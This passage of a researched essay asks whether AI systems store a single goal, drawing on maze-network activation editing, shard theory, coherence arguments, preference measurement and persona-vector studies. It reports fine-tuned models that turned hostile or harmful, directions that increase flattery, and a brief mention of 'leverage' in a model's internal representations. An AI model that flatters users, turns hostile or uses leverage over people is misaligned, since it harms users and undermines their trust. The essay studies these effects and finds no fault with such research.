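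Commenters on the post mostly doubted the second assumption. Search is slower than specialised shortcuts, and training favours methods that get good results with limited computation. A network might consider ten plans and pick the best, but most of its ability would then lie in producing those ten. A new target would change which plan it picked but might not change the kind of plans it produced.

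The chess engine Stockfish searches through possible moves, but it relies on shortcuts for judging which ones are likely to win. If someone changed its goal to having as many pawns as possible, those shortcuts would be of little use, and its tables of solved endgames would have to be removed.

Wentworth replied that many shortcuts depend on the environment and not on the goal. In a maze, for example, the straight-line distance is a rough guide to how far away any destination is. He also argued that people take on new tasks all the time, such as finding housing for 13 guests at two days' notice or shipping books abroad by Christmas, so their minds must have some search process that accepts new targets. But he conceded that most people act on habit most of the time and seldom use this search process.

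The exchange also showed that "changing the target" is ambiguous. A network might call its search procedure many times for small subgoals, as a person planning a trip looks up a train and then a hotel. Wentworth wants to change only the target of the outermost call, which sets the overall task. This works only if the network has an outermost call. A system made of habits that occasionally use search would have no single setting that determined what the searches were for.

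### One activation in a maze

Experimenters have changed the target of a small network, though the network is not known to contain a general search procedure. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, 2023) studied an agent that Langosco and others had trained to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always within the 5 × 5 squares at the top right, so going to the cheese and going to the top right earned almost the same reward, as with the red doors.

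When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the agent went to it in some mazes and to the corner in others. They examined 5,000 mazes in which the paths to the two places separate at a fork. Three distances, such as the distance from the fork to the cheese, predicted the agent's choice with 82.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 71.4 per cent for guessing "cheese" every time. The straight-line distance to the cheese helped to predict the choice even after the researchers accounted for the walking distance. Straight-line distance should not affect an agent that is only trying to reach the cheese in as few steps as possible, so visual closeness seems to trigger the behaviour.

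About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid that corresponds to the maze. In 11 of these channels, activity marked the location of the cheese. The researchers replaced the activations in these 11 channels with those from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore also carry a little information about something other than the cheese's location.

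Then they changed one activation out of 32,768, setting it to 5.5. It was in one of the channels, at the grid point that corresponded to another part of the maze. The agent often walked there and ignored the real cheese. The edit did not work for every destination, and it worked less well the further the destination was from the path to the top-right corner.

To compare different edits, Mini and colleagues took the probability of each correct step along a path and calculated the geometric mean:

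score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

In mazes of 13 × 13 squares, the average score was 0.647 when the researchers edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. On a ten-step path with exactly these scores, the probability of walking straight to the target would be about 1.3 and 2.6 per cent, respectively. Moving the actual cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese that the researchers had not found.

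Mini and colleagues call the channels goal representations. A more cautious description is that the channels represent where the cheese is, and the rest of the network tends to approach whatever location they mark. Under this description, the edit changes where the cheese appears to be without changing the tendency to approach it. The network recomputes the location from the image at every step, while the tendency persists in the weights, where Mini and colleagues did not look for it in this experiment. The agent also does not have one overriding goal, because it is still drawn to the corner when the marked location changes.

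### Many drives instead of one

Shard theory predicts this kind of mixture. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) summarises Pope and Alex Turner's view that human values are influences on decisions, or "shards", that become active in particular contexts. Suppose someone visits a friend, and the friend smiles. The smile triggers a reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the visit. Similar thoughts become more likely in similar situations, and over time the person comes to value the friendship.

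Applied to networks, the reasoning has four steps:

1. A reward strengthens the computations that led to it, in the kind of situation where they led to it.
2. Different situations reward different computations.
3. Training therefore leaves many drives, each of which is active in some contexts and not in others.
4. None of them has to represent the reward itself, and no single objective has to stand above them all.

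A simple formula shows how two drives could produce the behaviour in the maze, without specifying what the agent is ultimately trying to achieve. Suppose the corner always attracts the agent with a strength of 2, and the cheese attracts it with a strength of 12 divided by the straight-line distance between them in squares. When the cheese is 4 squares away, its strength is 3, so the agent goes to the cheese. At 12 squares, its strength is 1, so the agent goes to the corner.

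The same choices would fit a single utility function that gives credit for cheese and for the corner, with less credit for distant cheese, so a defender of a single objective could say that the agent maximises this function. This fit proves little because, as Hubinger and colleagues show, for any system one can define an objective that gives 1 to whatever the system does and 0 to everything else. A bottle cap, for example, perfectly achieves the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. The maze study also isn't independent support for shard theory, since Turner took part in it.

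In the AXRP interview, Pope divides human values into an ability to compare plans and prefer some to others, and a bias in which plans come to mind. People asked how to get someone's mother out of a burning building think first of firefighters, not of an explosion that would throw her body out of it. If networks are similar, part of what people call a network's values lies in how it generates options, and editing the standard it uses to compare them would leave that part unchanged. This strengthens the commenters' objection to Wentworth's proposal.

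### The brain's steering system

The biologist in Alexander's essay inferred from brain anatomy that motivation needs no separate part. Steve Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, interprets the anatomy differently. An article in the magazine Asterisk explains his theory that the brain consists of two interacting systems. A learning subsystem, which includes the neocortex and the striatum, starts out knowing very little and builds a model of the world. A steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is largely fixed from birth and supplies the signals that train the learning subsystem.

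The theory has to explain how circuits fixed by evolution can respond to ideas that people learn during their lives. A scientist who makes a mistake in front of an admired colleague feels ashamed, yet the hypothalamus contains no concept of a colleague. Byrnes proposes that the learning subsystem contains "Thought Assessors", circuits that each learn to predict one signal from the steering subsystem. At first an assessor receives input from many neurons. The connections that help it predict the signal remain, and the others weaken. Eventually the thought of the colleague is enough to activate the assessor for shame, although the steering subsystem has learned nothing about colleagues.

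Some evidence fits this division. A 2023 study found that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types is in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where the most inborn detail should be according to the theory. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron that send separate signals to different parts of a learning centre. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to how closely a note matches the song of an older bird, and these error signals are suppressed when the bird sings to a mate. The article calls the theory far from validated in its details, and these findings are also consistent with other theories in which the brain has many training signals.

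If Byrnes is right, the engineer was right to expect a separate part in the brain, but that part works more like a teacher than a stored goal. It gives many intermediate rewards, for food, warmth, play and company. It does not contain the aim of surviving or having children, because rewards for those would come too late to guide learning.

A person's hypothalamus continues to reward and punish throughout life, but a language model has no counterpart to it once training is over. So even if brains have a distinct steering system, that is no reason to expect one inside a language model, where any lasting tendencies have to be in the weights.

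### Whether consistency requires a single goal

Critics of shard theory object that people do not simply act on whichever drive is strongest. People make plans and keep to them, and they try to avoid switching back and forth between careers. According to a well-known argument, capable AI systems are likely to face even more pressure to be consistent.

The pressure to have consistent preferences comes from the "money pump", which Johan Gustafsson examines in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a penny to exchange an item for one they prefer. If they start with C, they will pay to exchange it for B, then B for A, then A for C, and end up with the item they started with and three fewer pennies.

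Elliott Thornley sets out the wider argument in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023):

1. Theorems show that an agent is liable to choose strategies that are worse for it than some available alternative, unless its choices look like those of an expected-utility maximiser. Such an agent adds up the utilities of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, and picks the action with the highest total.
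2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not choose such strategies.
3. So their choices will look like those of an expected-utility maximiser.

Thornley rejects the first premise. An agent can avoid sure losses even if it has no settled preference between some of its options. Suppose it has no preference between a week in the mountains and a week at the sea, and would still have none if choosing the mountains also meant losing $10. A trader could get it to swap the mountain holiday for the sea, and then the sea for the mountain holiday minus $10, which leaves it worse off. The agent can prevent this by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already turned down. It then refuses the second swap, and it still has no utility function that ranks every option.

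The philosopher Adam Bales disputes the argument more broadly. According to Harris's summary of his paper, Bales considers three claims false: that AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and that we can predict the behaviour of agents that maximise expected utility.

Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that an advanced system will behave as if it maximised a utility function. A system with many drives could behave this way if training had balanced them well enough, just as a circuit can add without containing a statement of its aim. The argument therefore gives a reason to expect capable systems to behave more consistently, but not to expect them to have a stored objective.

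### Five hundred outcomes, two at a time

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues measured how consistent language models' preferences are. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed 23 models two descriptions at a time and required each model to answer only "A" or "B". They asked repeatedly and reversed the order of the options.

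They then fitted a utility to each outcome. Since a model's answers can vary, each utility is a bell curve with a mean μ and a variance σ². The predicted probability that the model prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ turns a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the fraction is 1 and the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time. When the formula predicts a model's choices well, the model's preferences are close to a single ranking.

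Larger models fitted the formula better. Mazeika and colleagues also drew sets of three outcomes and looked for cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of the sets, but the largest models produced one in less than 1 per cent. The researchers conclude that these models have value systems in a meaningful sense and are not merely repeating opinions from their training data.

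The low rate of cycles is good evidence of a consistent pattern, but the pattern could come from the model's knowledge rather than its goals. A capable model asked which of two cities is larger would also produce few cycles, because it has a fair idea of each city's population, but this would not show that it wants cities to be large. Similarly, a model that has learned from text how desirable people find various outcomes could use that knowledge to rank 500 of them consistently.

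The format of the questions also matters. If the only allowed answers are "A" and "B", a model cannot answer "no preference". If it always picks the first option and each pair is asked in both orders, each outcome wins half the time, and the method records this habit as a tie. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell tested models' cultural preferences and found that answers to the same question were highly unstable across formats. Their results do not cancel the trend towards fewer cycles, but they make it harder to attribute a ranking to the model independently of the question format.

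Mazeika and colleagues also report internal representations of utility. As with probes for truth, the activations can contain information about a ranking that does not guide what the model does. In another experiment, they retrained a model so that its preferences matched those of a citizens' assembly, and its political bias fell in new situations too. This suggests that training can change the pattern of preferences as a whole, but it does not show whether the model stores that pattern in one place.

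### Directions that change a model's character

In other experiments from 2025, researchers did change activations, and found that some directions affect behaviour across many topics. These experiments followed a discovery by Betley and others, who trained GPT-4o further on code with undisclosed security flaws. The resulting model also gave hostile or harmful answers to some questions unrelated to code.

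In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI's researchers used a sparse autoencoder to compare such models' activations before and after the extra training. They found several features that seemed to correspond to personas, or kinds of character. The most influential was strongly active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Increasing its activation made a normal model give harmful answers, and reducing it made a retrained model give fewer. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored the original behaviour.

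In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Anthropic's researchers instructed open models to display a trait, such as flattery, and then to avoid it. They subtracted the average activations for the second set of answers from the average for the first, which gave a direction for that trait. Adding the flattery direction to the models' activations made them flatter users more. When later training made a model more prone to a trait, its activations had usually shifted along that trait's direction.

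These results count against the idea that a model is only a collection of unrelated habits, because what it learned about code would then have affected only its code. But a persona is not an objective. A tendency to flatter affects answers about both poems and tax returns without specifying an outcome that the model tries to bring about. Words such as "leverage" in Claude's J-space are closer to an intention, but they are specific to one situation, whereas a persona learned in training recurs in new conversations until more training changes it.

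### Steering without a single store

Being able to redirect a network by changing one activation or one direction does not show that the goal is located there. Suppose that all eleven channels in the maze network contribute equally to its tendency to move toward a location, and that later layers add the contributions. Raising one channel by 5.5 then has the same effect as raising all eleven by 0.5. The researcher can control the total through one channel even though the network normally spreads it over eleven.

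Ablation, which removes part of a network, is a better test of whether a goal depends on one place, as long as the network keeps the relevant abilities. Reducing OpenAI's persona feature is closer to such a test than increasing it, but several features contributed to the change in character. If someone removed the eleven channels from the maze network, the undiscovered circuits would probably still make the agent look for cheese.

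The General Problem Solver also kept the target separate from the means of reaching it, so a user could enter a new target and the program would try to reach it with the same operations. The maze network only partly has this property, because an edited target works well near the route that the network learned to follow and badly far from it.

### Errors on long tasks

A stored goal should also persist, which would let a system notice during a long task that it had drifted off course and return. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured something related. They ran leading models repeatedly on the same tasks and split the models' errors into bias, which is the same from run to run, and variance, which changes. "Error-incoherence" is the share of error that comes from variance.

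With squared errors, the calculation is simple. Suppose the right answer is 10 and each system runs twice:

| Answers | Average | Bias squared | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 and 14 | 14 | 16 | 0 | 0% |
| 12 and 16 | 14 | 16 | 4 | 20% |
| 6 and 14 | 10 | 0 | 16 | 100% |

Hägele and colleagues found that errors became more incoherent as models spent longer reasoning and acting, on all the tasks and models they measured. Larger models were more coherent in some experiments and less coherent in others, and the researchers think size alone is unlikely to remove the incoherence.

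This is evidence against a network that steadily pursues one wrong objective, since such a network should fail in the same way each time. It is weaker evidence about whether the network has a goal at all. A beginner at darts aims at the same spot on every throw and still scatters the darts, and a faulty calculator that always adds 4 makes consistent errors without aiming at anything. Variance's share of the error can also rise because bias has fallen. If the squared bias in the second row dropped from 16 to 4, error-incoherence would rise from 20 to 50 per cent, although the answers would be no more scattered.

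Hägele and colleagues and Mazeika and colleagues measured different things to reach their seemingly conflicting conclusions about whether larger models are more coherent. When a model chooses between two descriptions, it answers with one letter, so its preference has no time to drift. A model could rank 500 outcomes consistently and still lose track of the one it was working towards after a hundred steps. Researchers could test this by measuring the same preferences at the beginning and end of a long task and checking whether the model's actions in between followed them.
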